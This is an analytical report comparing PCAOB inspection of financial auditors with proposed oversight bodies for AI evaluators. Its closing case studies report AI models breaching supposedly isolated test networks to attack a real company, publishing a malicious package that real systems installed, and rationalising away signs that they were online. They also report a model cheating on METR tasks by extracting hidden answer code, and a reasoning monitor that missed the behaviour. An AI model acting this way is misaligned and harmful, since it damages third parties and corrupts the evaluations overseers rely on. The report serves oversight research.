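The board opened a disciplinary case in April 2008. The hearing officer decided it without a full hearing because nobody disputed the main facts. He revoked the firm's registration and permanently barred Gately from working for any registered firm, and the board agreed. Gately argued to the SEC that his circumstances had made cooperation impossible. The SEC rejected this because he had completed 14 audits in the same period. Jim Hamilton's World of Securities Regulation (2010) notes that the SEC gave weight to the audit reports he issued while the inspectors' requests were outstanding. The SEC ruled that failing to cooperate breaks the rule whatever the auditor's state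 of mind, but that a bar requires worse conduct, such as recklessness. It upheld both sanctions in August 2010, 28 months after the case began.

Gately signed all 14 reports before the disciplinary case began, so the secrecy of the hearing did not hide them. But the Act also makes inspections confidential, so his clients had no official warning that he was refusing to show his files. The public could first learn of the case in October 2009, when the SEC's *Order Denying Request for Non-Public Hearing* (2009) made the appeal public. The SEC reasoned that its own proceedings are public unless it orders otherwise, so in practice secrecy covers the stages before an appeal reaches the SEC.

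### Reputation and delay

Section 105 of Sarbanes-Oxley closes the board's hearings to the public unless the board finds a reason to open them and the accused auditor agrees (Ho, *Enforcement Staff Supports Legislation to Make PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings Public*). An appeal to the SEC also suspends the sanction, and the board cannot announce the sanction until the suspension ends.

Supporters of secrecy argue that an accusation can ruin an auditor before anyone has proved it. Clients buy an auditor's credibility, and a company may change firms rather than explain to shareholders why its auditor faces disciplinary charges. Arthur Andersen had collapsed by the time the Supreme Court overturned its conviction.

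The argument against secrecy is that it rewards delay. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a small firm earns $400,000 a year from auditing issuers and spends $250,000 a year fighting a case that it knows will eventually end in the loss of its registration. If the case is secret and its clients stay, the firm nets $150,000 for each year it litigates. If the case is public and half of its clients leave, it loses $50,000 a year, so it has a reason to settle.

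Publicity would also press innocent firms to settle, because they would face the same trade-off. How much this matters depends on how often the PCAOB makes wrong accusations. Outsiders cannot tell, because cases that the board drops stay secret.

There is better evidence that delay does harm. Senator Jack Reed described a firm that issued at least 29 audit reports on public companies during its disciplinary case, without those companies knowing about the case (Reed (2017)). PCAOB enforcement staff complained in Bloomberg Law's *An Introduction to the PCAOB Enforcement Program* that an accused auditor can win new clients. In March 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that accounting firms try to "slow roll" PCAOB cases to put off disclosure for years (National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026)).

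Reed argues that secrecy also weakens deterrence, because other auditors cannot learn from a case they have never heard of. Even published orders can omit information investors need. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, reported in its investigation *Auditing Watchdog Hides Information from Investors* that the PCAOB left the names of client companies out of its disciplinary orders.

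Reed and Senator Chuck Grassley first introduced a bill to open the hearings in 2011, and Flook (2021), in *Senate Bill would Open up PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings*, reported that its wording had not changed ten years later. The latest version, the U.S. Senate's *PCAOB Enforcement Transparency Act of 2025* (2025), would make hearings public unless the board orders otherwise, which would let the board protect a firm in a doubtful case. A compromise would be to publish a case once the hearing officer has ruled against the auditor. This would protect firms from unproven accusations, and they could no longer keep a case secret by prolonging an appeal.

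### Lawsuits after *SEC v. Jarkesy*

Some accused auditors want to take their cases away from the PCAOB. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees juries in many civil cases, applies when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. The SEC could no longer decide such cases in its own hearings. It then dropped two contested in-house cases against accountants (Peavler, Singer and Désiré, 2024, *SEC Dismisses In-House Proceedings Against Accountants Following Jarkesy*).

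The Supreme Court's Jarkesy ruling threatens the PCAOB more than the SEC, because the PCAOB has no power to sue in federal court (Bloomberg Government's *Audit Watchdog's Future at Risk After Supreme Court's SEC Ruling* (2024)). Thomson Reuters' *After Jarkesy, Three Auditor Suits Test the PCAOB's Enforcement Powers* describes three lawsuits that followed. In one, anonymous auditors say they face expulsion from the profession and fines of more than $1 million each. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group, represents them. Its *Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) argues that they have a right to a jury and a federal judge, and objects to how the hearing officer was appointed.

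The auditors' strongest argument is that the PCAOB's hearings closely resemble the SEC hearings that the Supreme Court rejected. But the Court was ruling on fraud, and most PCAOB cases allege that an auditor broke professional standards. Firms also agree to cooperate with the board when they register. A court could require a jury for fines, which look like punishment, and still let the board revoke registrations.

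Courts must also decide when an auditor may sue. In a separate case, the PCAOB argued that an auditor who objects to how it ran a hearing must go to the SEC first and then to a court of appeals, but it accepted that objections to the board's whole structure are different (Jim Hamilton's World of Securities Regulation, *PCAOB defends enforcement review*, 2023).

In late September 2025, one audit firm settled with the board and dropped its lawsuit (Corso 2025, *Accounting Firm Drops Case Over PCAOB's In-House Courts*). The anonymous auditors filed their motion the same week. In another PCAOB case that raised similar issues, the court postponed oral argument from November 2025 to May 2026, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *PCAOB Faces Constitutional Showdown After Jarkesy*.

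Auditors who win these lawsuits could lose the secrecy of PCAOB disciplinary proceedings. The SEC can sue auditors, and if it took over the contested cases, clients could read the accusations on the day it filed them.

### Four parts of independence

A regulator is independent if nobody with a stake in its decisions controls its leaders, its money or its findings. The table divides independence into four parts.

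| Part | What it means | Position at the PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who chooses the leaders | The SEC appoints all five board members |
| Removal | Who can dismiss them, and for what | The SEC can dismiss them without giving a reason |
| Budget | Who decides how much they can spend | The SEC approves the budget and the fee on issuers |
| Reversal of findings | Who can overrule them | The SEC can change sanctions and inspection findings |

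Congress gave all four powers to the SEC, and the President picks the SEC's chairman. The PCAOB is therefore much more independent of audit firms than the old Public Oversight Board was, but it is not independent of the government.

### Removal

Congress originally allowed the SEC to dismiss board members only for good cause. A small Nevada audit firm that the PCAOB had criticised and was investigating, and the Free Enterprise Fund, a campaign group, challenged this rule in court. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) the Supreme Court ruled for them on this point by five votes to four. The President could not freely dismiss SEC commissioners, and they could not freely dismiss board members. The Court held that these two layers of protection gave the President too little control over people who exercise government power. It struck out the good-cause rule and left the board's powers intact.

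The SEC has since used its freedom to replace the board's leaders after each change of party in the White House:

- At the end of 2017 it replaced the whole board for the first time, according to a governance report that the House Financial Services Committee published. It had a reason besides politics, because PCAOB staff had leaked inspection plans to KPMG.
- In June 2021 it removed the chairman, William Duhnke, and invited candidates for all five seats.
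- In July 2025 the chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and the SEC again sought candidates for all five seats (Forman and Karageorge (2026), in *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors*). She was nine months into a new five-year term.

In the spring of 2025, two months before Williams left, the House of Representatives passed a version of President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate removed the provision.

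On January 30, 2026, the SEC appointed four new members: Demetrios Logothetis as chairman, Mark Calabria, Kyle Hauptman and Steven Laughton. Calabria was working at the White House budget office, and Hauptman chaired the federal credit union regulator (SEC (2026)). Their terms end in different years to keep one administration from choosing everyone at once, but this does little when the SEC can ask the whole board to leave.

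There is a good democratic argument for political control of the board, because the board can end an auditor's career and voters should be able to change how it uses that power. But this control also means firms can expect a strict board to be temporary. Duhnke and Williams each served as chair for about 42 months. A case that lasts 28 months, as Gately's did, and starts at a random point in a 42-month term has a two-in-three chance (28/42) of outlasting the chair. Nobody has shown that firms drag out cases in the hope of a friendlier board, but the turnover gives them a reason to, and secrecy makes waiting easier.

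### Budgets

The board's budget has fallen in each of the last two years.

| Year | Budget | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $399.7 million | |
| 2026 | $362.1 million | −9.4% |
| 2027 | $350 million | −3.3% |

The 2026 figures come from the SEC (2026), which also cut the chair's pay by 52% and other board members' pay by 42%. The board approved the 2027 budget in November 2026, subject to SEC approval (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

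A 12% cut over two years, before inflation, is far from crippling, and paying board members less does not make inspections worse. The cut to enforcement is more significant. Forman and Karageorge report that the 2026 budget cut the enforcement division's funding by 15%, more than it cut the board's budget as a whole. George Botic, the acting chair after Williams, also dropped enforcement from his list of the three main ways the board protects investors and replaced it with greater openness about audits.

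### Enforcement before and after July 2025

Cornerstone Research counted 33 cases that the board finalised in 2025 about how an auditor performed an audit. The board finalised 28 of them before Williams left on July 22 and five afterwards. Fines in these cases totalled $17.6 million, and the board imposed more than 98% of that before she left.

The drop from 28 to five exaggerates the change, because the board had recently been finishing many of its cases early in the year. It finalised 18 in the first quarter of 2025 and 18 in the same quarter of 2024. The second half of earlier years is a fairer comparison. The board finalised ten cases in the second half of 2024, still under Williams. At that pace it would have finalised about nine between July 23 and the end of December, so five is a fall of a little over two fifths, a gap small enough to be chance. Compared with the second half of 2023,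 when the board finalised 29, the fall is about four fifths.

Fines in 2025 totaled half of the $35.5 million imposed in 2024, but a single $25 million fine made up most of the 2024 amount. Without it, the 2024 total would have been $10.5 million, well below that of 2025.

The slowdown lasted into 2026, which makes chance a poor explanation. The order against the Hong Kong firm Zhen Hui in July 2026 was the board's first since January. The enforcement division also had three heads in seven months. Its director retired at the end of 2025, William Ryan took over temporarily (Accounting Today's *PCAOB names new acting director of enforcement*), and George Demos succeeded him in June 2026 (PCAOB (2026)).

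Even so, these counts cover only cases the board has finished, many of which began years earlier. Investigations are secret too, so new ones may be under way without the public knowing.

### New offices and closed ones

*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. In the strategic plan it approved three months later, the board promises to engage more deeply with investors. It can do both if other staff take over the office's work, but investors lose an office whose only job was to speak for them.

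On November 10, 2026, the board announced that it had divided its enforcement staff into five units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units* (Umesh, 2026) describes what each unit will do.

| Unit | Stated remit |
|---|---|
| Strategic Risk | Audit failures linked to signs of fraud and to material accounting issues |
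| Super Intelligence | Emerging risks from the use of superintelligence in public company audits, and support for its appropriate use |
| Global Network Firm | Cases against the largest firms, and other complex matters |
| Non-Affiliate Firm | Cases against smaller registered firms |
| International | Cases against firms outside the United States, with help from foreign regulators |

The Super Intelligence Unit is unusual for a group of investigators because it has to both encourage the use of a tool and punish its misuse, and those aims can conflict. The other four units divide the work sensibly, but they will share a division whose funding the board cut in 2026, so specialisation may not produce more cases.

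The units are also meant to work closely with the SEC, which has been adding its own staff for the same kind of case. The SEC created a group for auditor misconduct in March 2026 and merged it into a larger unit for accounting fraud in August (Mondaq's *SEC Creates Financial Reporting And Accounting Unit In Enforcement Division* (2026)). The National Law Review article suggested the SEC might be replacing the PCAOB as the main enforcer against auditors. Ryan Wolfe, chief accountant of the SEC's enforcement division, said there was room for both (Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*).

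### Was the earlier board too harsh?

Atkins said in January 2026 that regulators must protect investors without placing "excessive burdens" on businesses, and called the fee that funds the PCAOB a tax on public companies. SEC Commissioner Peirce (2024) had argued that regulators should not turn first to a formal case, particularly when an auditor was merely negligent.

Cornerstone's figures lend this some support. Williams's board imposed 76% of all the fines for auditing actions in the PCAOB's history. It fined 97% of the firms and people it sanctioned in those cases, compared with fewer than half in the rest of the PCAOB's history. Only one of the 2025 cases referred to a restatement, so few involved accounts known to be wrong. A third alleged only poor quality control, and the median fine on a firm in those cases was $500,000, against $60,000 where the firm had broken only auditing standards.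 An audit firm could reasonably conclude that the board was punishing weak procedures more heavily than bad audits.

That conclusion is premature. The firms in the quality-control cases may have been larger, and a fine has to be bigger to matter to a large firm. Weak quality control can also affect hundreds of audits at once, as it did at Marcum. The lack of restatements is weak evidence of how bad the audits were, because the accounts are usually right even when the audit was careless.

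This last point is also the best objection to the new policy. Under the strategic plan, the board will aim its enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that auditors do 1,000 careless audits and 30 of them leave a material error in the accounts. If the board punishes one careless audit in 20, whatever the result, it will punish 50. If it punishes only those that cause harm, and still catches one in 20, it will punish one or two. A careless auditor would then face almost no risk of punishment, and could not know in advance which audits would cause harm.

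Critics see a wider pattern in which the SEC has tamed the PCAOB, and a CLS Blue Sky Blog post discusses whether the Big Four's sharply better inspection results in 2025 are part of it. The evidence that the SEC has tamed the board is much stronger for enforcement than for inspection. The board has finalised fewer cases, has less money for enforcement and has narrowed its aims, whereas inspection results began to improve before the new board members arrived.

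The SEC's new unit might make up for some of the loss by bringing cases in open court, which would avoid both the secrecy and the *Jarkesy* problem. But the SEC brought only two cases against auditors in 2025, and its staff has shrunk by 18%. Moving auditor discipline to the SEC would also put it directly under an agency whose leadership changes with the White House.

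## Who checks AI evaluators now, and proposals for an inspecting body

A firm that audits issuers must accept inspection by somebody outside the profession, regardless of how the SEC's politics change. No comparable inspector exists for artificial intelligence (AI) evaluators, the outside bodies that test AI models or assess a developer's safety claims and report their judgment. Like investors reading an audit opinion, people who rely on these judgments seldom see the work behind them.

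### Three kinds of work

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, sort the work by what the evaluator examines.

| Work | What the evaluator does | Who has the skills |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Measures what a model can do and tries to provoke harmful behaviour | Machine-learning engineers and specialists in fields such as biology |
| Governance audit | Checks how the developer manages risk, mostly from its documents | Compliance auditors |
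| Security audit | Checks whether outsiders could get into the developer's systems and take its models or data | Security professionals |

Model tests also differ in how much the evaluator can see. In a black-box test, the evaluator sends the model questions and reads the answers, as any customer could. In a white-box test, the evaluator also studies the model's internal workings, and grey-box tests fall in between.

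Suppose a developer's safety policy requires it to test whether a new model can help someone make a dangerous virus, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 60% of the test questions correctly (an invented threshold). A model tester writes the questions and runs the test. A governance auditor checks that the company ran the test and acted on the result. A security auditor checks that a thief could not copy the model and remove the safeguards. The governance auditor could honestly give the company a clean report even if the 60% threshold is far too lenient, because the company followed its own policy.

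### Who does the work and who pays

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists candidates for this work on the most capable, or "frontier", models, including specialist AI-testing companies and nonprofits, law firms, accounting firms, security testers and government bodies. Most outside assessments so far have relied on public information. When a developer gives an evaluator confidential access, the two usually negotiate a private contract, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. Sometimes the public does not learn the evaluator's name.

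Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test models. Taxpayers fund them, so they do not rely on developers for income, but they need developers' cooperation if no law gives them access.

Evaluators may also work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded outside evaluators and committed his company to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see much more than visitors do. But working beside the same people every day may make them reluctant to criticise, and a company can withdraw its commitment because no law requires it.

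When the developer pays, the evaluator has the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues argue that a fee that does not depend on the result is necessary but not sufficient, because the evaluator may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. Other professions limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. This is hard to copy in an industry with so few frontier developers, because an evaluator would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit.

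Shareholdings are another problem. Many people with the right expertise own shares in frontier developers, so excluding them all might leave too few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the developer they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

### Illinois: an audit without an inspector

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. The law, SB 315 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year.

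The audit is a governance audit. The Act requires a developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it handles catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. The state lists the topics the framework must cover, but the developer sets its own danger thresholds. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report.

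#### Who may act as auditor

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

The Act sets up no licence, register or professional board for these auditors, as James and Chase Malackowski point out in *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (The Korea Times, 2026). They founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would gain from a new profession, but the text of the Act supports them on this point. They say the large accounting firms know how to audit against a written framework and will hire technical staff, but will find it hard to build the staff's expertise into an audit method that meets independence rules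 and auditing standards. Specialist AI evaluators already have technical expertise, but they test models and do not usually certify compliance.

The Malackowskis also argue that the Act rules out many of these evaluators because they have research relationships with the developers. This seems to overstate the ban, which covers financial interests. An evaluator that had done unpaid research with a developer could probably still audit it. The Act does not expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, even though research cited in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that financial auditors do worse work for clients willing to buy such services from them later.

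#### Who inspects the auditor

The Act assigns nobody to inspect the auditors' work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security.

An inspector would also have trouble finding out what the auditor did. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, but it may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of papers. These limits make sense for documents that a hostile government might want to steal. But a PCAOB inspector judges an audit by the evidence in the audit file. If an Illinois auditor left most of the evidence with the developer, anyone checking the audit would also have to go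 to the developer, and would depend on it having kept the same documents.

#### What follows bad work

The Act's penalties apply to developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. For the smallest developer the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer that hires no auditor can be fined, but the Act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report. The attorney general might argue that a sham audit is not the independent audit the Act requires, and so penalise the developer, but the auditor could still work for other developers.

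A federal scheme could replace the Illinois audits. The Act lets a developer comply through a federal law or guidance document that the state has recognised as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits, but they need not provide for anyone to inspect the auditors.

### California, Europe and the White House

California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the Illinois law's most significant departure from the California and New York laws.

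California has regulated the auditors instead. AB 1405, a law on the registration of AI auditors, took its final form on September 9, 2026 (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises the March version of the bill, which would require auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency, follow industry standards, avoid conflicts of interest and keep clients' information confidential. The agency would also manage reports of misconduct. The title changed from "enrollment" to "registration" before the bill became law, so other details may have changed too.

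Audit firms registered with the PCAOB must let its inspectors choose audits and read the files. A register that relies on reports of misconduct catches bad work only if someone notices it and complains. A developer has little reason to complain about an evaluator that was too lenient, and the public usually cannot tell when this happens.

The register may also cover few audits of frontier developers. A California State Assembly analysis of the 2025 version defines a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires an independent auditor to perform on an AI system or model. If the final law kept that definition, it would not cover the Illinois audits, which no California statute requires. Illinois would then have compulsory audits and California would have registered auditors, but neither state would have both.

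The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) asks developers that sign it to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. It allows exceptions, such as when a developer has looked for a suitable evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary, and the code does not create an inspector for the evaluators. The European Commission can test models itself, so it can check an evaluator's conclusions, but this is different from reviewing the evaluator's work.

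Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so it sets no legal penalty for a company that hires a poor auditor. Days later, President Trump named Jay Clayton, who chaired the SEC when it replaced the entire PCAOB board in 2017, to lead federal oversight of AI.

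### Proposals that borrow from the PCAOB

#### An audit oversight board

Raji and colleagues (2022) compared 13 audit schemes, from children's toys to nursing homes, and reviewed research on what makes audits work. They were mainly concerned with systems that make decisions about people, such as hiring software. One of their examples is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. HireVue commissioned a consultancy to audit its product, but the audit covered the documentation for only one assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. HireVue also required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the report.

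The researchers conclude that an outside audit can be little more than self-assessment when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may see. They cite the PCAOB's experience to argue for an audit oversight board, either inside a public agency or separate from it. The board would monitor auditors, set the standards and expected scope of their work, and discipline those who broke the rules. It could also decide whether companies must change auditors periodically and whether auditors may sell them other services.

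One proposal would have a professional organisation accredit auditors instead of the state licensing them, partly because licensing tends to reduce the number of auditors available. Accredited auditors could include journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. A register would make every audit result available, at least in summary.

#### Public testers for the most dangerous questions

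To decide who should do each kind of work, Stein and colleagues (2024) studied nine existing audit regimes, mostly in the United States. They ranked them on how severe and uncertain the risks were, how costly it was to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies did much of the auditing where these were high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Where they were lower, as in company accounts, private auditors did most of it and public bodies oversaw them.

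Applying this pattern to AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as help with weapons. Private firms could do governance audits, most security audits and black-box tests, under public oversight that includes accreditation and penalties for poor work.

The study describes who audits in each industry, but the researchers say it does not measure how well the audits work. Their recommendation therefore assumes that each industry's arrangement suits its risks. History may also have shaped these arrangements. For example, the accounting profession audited itself before Enron, even though the risks of bad accounts were no lower then.

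They estimate that a public body doing this work in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of staff, and that a single threat might take up to a dozen auditors. Their estimate for overseeing accounting is fewer than 30 people. That figure can't include the PCAOB's inspectors, because the board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong in 2022 to review a handful of audits. A public body that inspected private AI evaluators as closely as the PCAOB inspects accounting firms would probably need many more than 30 people.

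#### An "auditor of auditors"

Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose the body most like the PCAOB, a nonprofit whose standards would need final government approval. It would accredit evaluators, check whether they met the standards, revoke the accreditation of those that did not, and fine them or refer serious cases for enforcement. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with developers for experts.

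The researchers suggest that the inspecting body could measure audit quality by giving a second evaluator the same access to repeat an audit, and by tracking how often evaluators given the same evidence reach the same conclusion. Audit reports would also state their level of assurance on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, which the researchers consider the best current practice, the evaluator relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the evaluator could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

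The paper has more than 40 authors, including staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test models and which such a body would presumably oversee. These staff have useful experience, but also an interest in how strict the body would be. The paper notes that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

Because legislation may take years, Brundage and colleagues also want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports on the quality of evaluators in the meantime. Such reports could embarrass a careless evaluator but could not force it to open its files, and developers would be paying for criticism of evaluators they had chosen.

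### Where the proposals disagree

| | Raji and colleagues | Stein and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the most sensitive work | A wide range of accredited outsiders | Government staff, or auditors the government appoints | Mainly private evaluators |
| Who chooses and pays them | A regulator or accreditor chooses, or a central fund pays | The government chooses, with money from public budgets and industry fees | Developers for now, with urgent research into alternatives |
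| Who oversees them | A board inside or outside a public agency | A public body that also tests models itself | A nonprofit with government-approved standards |

#### Public or private testers

Brundage and colleagues do not want to depend entirely on governments for technical expertise and speed. Stein and colleagues accept that public bodies are often slower but think independence matters more when a mistake could harm many people. If governments can't hire enough experts, private evaluators will do the testing, even if lawmakers intended otherwise. But if governments can, there is a good case for letting only a small group see the most dangerous test results.

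A public body that both tests AI models and judges private testers has nobody above it to check its own tests. The PCAOB avoids this problem because it does not audit issuers itself.

#### Who pays

Raji and colleagues have the best evidence on payment. In a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the company they audited. Car owners who can choose their own inspection station also tend to pick lenient ones. Congress still lets issuers choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, so the PCAOB's record is evidence about inspecting auditors whose clients pay them. That is closer to the arrangement Brundage and colleagues would accept for now, though they wanted progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026.

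#### Who controls the overseer

Raji and colleagues leave open whether their board should be part of the government. Brundage and colleagues worry that one government, the AI industry or the evaluators might capture the new body. They would fund it from several sources, reserve a significant share of board seats for people from outside the AI and evaluation industries, and let several governments appoint and remove members. No single government could then replace the whole board, as the SEC has done at the PCAOB. But governments that compete over AI would have to agree on the board's members, and each would have to accept its judgment of evaluators that test that country's own models.

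## Whether inspection would discipline AI evaluators

The proposals for an inspecting body rest on an analogy. Inspection seems to have made company audits better, so it should make AI evaluations better too. This is an inference from another industry, and it needs seven premises:

1. Evaluators leave a record that somebody else can re-examine.
2. There is a standard to judge the record by.
3. The inspector has the skill to judge it and the developer's permission to see it.
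4. Inspection is likely enough to affect how evaluators work.
5. A bad finding costs the evaluator something.
6. The inspector survives political pressure.
7. Evaluators respond by testing better, and not just by writing more.

Two evaluations from 2026 put these premises under strain.

### Irregular's open test environment

Irregular is a security company that several competing AI developers used to test their models. It builds simulated company networks and measures how well a model can attack them. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

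Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the instructions told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude attacked the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw.

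Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the break-ins until Anthropic searched its records in July 2026. The earliest it has found dates from January. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its staff had checked the fictional name but missed the little-known real site. It adds that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps, and that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

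#### Before the fact

An inspector visiting Irregular that spring would probably have found nothing by reading test records at random. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that ended in a break-in, so an inspector who read 1,000 of them would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Testing the environment would have been better. If the fault was present every time a scenario ran, the inspector could have found it by trying to load an outside web page from a test machine. The finding would have resembled a common PCAOB criticism, that a firm relied on a control (here, network isolation) without testing it.

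But an inspector who asked only the PCAOB's main question, whether the evidence supported the conclusion, might have found no deficiency. A fault that disturbs one run in 10,000 barely changes a model's score. The people harmed had no part in the evaluation, so the inspector would have needed a separate rule on containment. Anthropic wrote afterwards that a test range with only fictional targets may appear low-risk, so such a rule might not have existed before July.

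#### After the fact

Anthropic lists checks that could have caught the fault, including confirming every route to the internet before testing, watching the logs during the tests and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. An inspector could also have counted incidents across all of Irregular's clients, which no single developer could do. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Irregular told the four developers about the problem in late July and that they disclosed it separately, with Google last. In August The Record reported that Irregular would not clarify whether there were other incidents it had not disclosed. Irregular's later account gave no total, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

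An inspector whose reports were as slow and anonymous as the PCAOB's would have done little better.

An inspector who wrote up the case in August would also probably have repeated Anthropic's July diagnosis, which described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' behaviour. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded instead that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had taken reckless actions to finish the task.

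### METR's three time horizons

The model-testing group METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended on how METR scored these cheating attempts.

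| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if METR drops the four attempts that involved cheating. The time horizon is therefore below 20 hours on the first method, above 20 on the second and about 20 on the third.

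METR said none of its three figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

An inspector who read the file before publication could not have faulted METR for choosing a convenient scoring rule, because METR had a standard rule and reported the results that other rules would have given. METR's reasoning from the evidence to its conclusion is more open to criticism. PCAOB inspectors fault auditors who rely on a client's data without testing it, and an AI inspector would ask how METR had checked OpenAI's scores. If METR had no good answer, a finding against it would be fair but modest, because it told readers where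 the scores came from.

Inspecting the same file a year later would add little. Somebody may eventually find the right figures for a company whose accounts are wrong, but nobody will find a right time horizon, because the number depends on how the evaluator chooses to treat cheating. METR's conclusion would clearly have been wrong if GPT-5.6 Sol had gone on to automate AI research by itself, but if it did not, that is only weak evidence that the evaluation was sound.

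### Testing the premises

#### A record to re-examine

PCAOB inspectors can judge an audit long after it ends because the auditor has to keep work papers. An AI evaluator can keep a much fuller record, because software can save a transcript of everything the model wrote and did. An audit inspector can't rerun a client's year, but an inspector of AI evaluations can repeat a test or restart it partway through with one detail changed. Anthropic did this with the run that produced the booby-trapped package and found that stronger hints that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did until the evidence was unambiguous.

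An inspector who repeats a test can miss a rare fault. If a scenario goes wrong once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 repeats will miss the problem about nine times in ten. The inspector also needs the same versions of the model and the test environment, and evaluators do not always record which versions they used. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary, proposes a dated note for each run that lists the version of the environment, its network settings, the permitted targets and the safeguards on the model. Without such notes, an evaluator that discovers a fault may be unable to tell earlier clients whether the fault affected them.

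The volume of records is a harder problem. After its first search missed a break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to read the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. It also tested a monitor that reads the models' reasoning, and found that the monitor would have missed the booby-trapped package because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Inspectors who use AI to read AI records could be misled in the same way. Even so, this premise is stronger for AI evaluators than for auditors.

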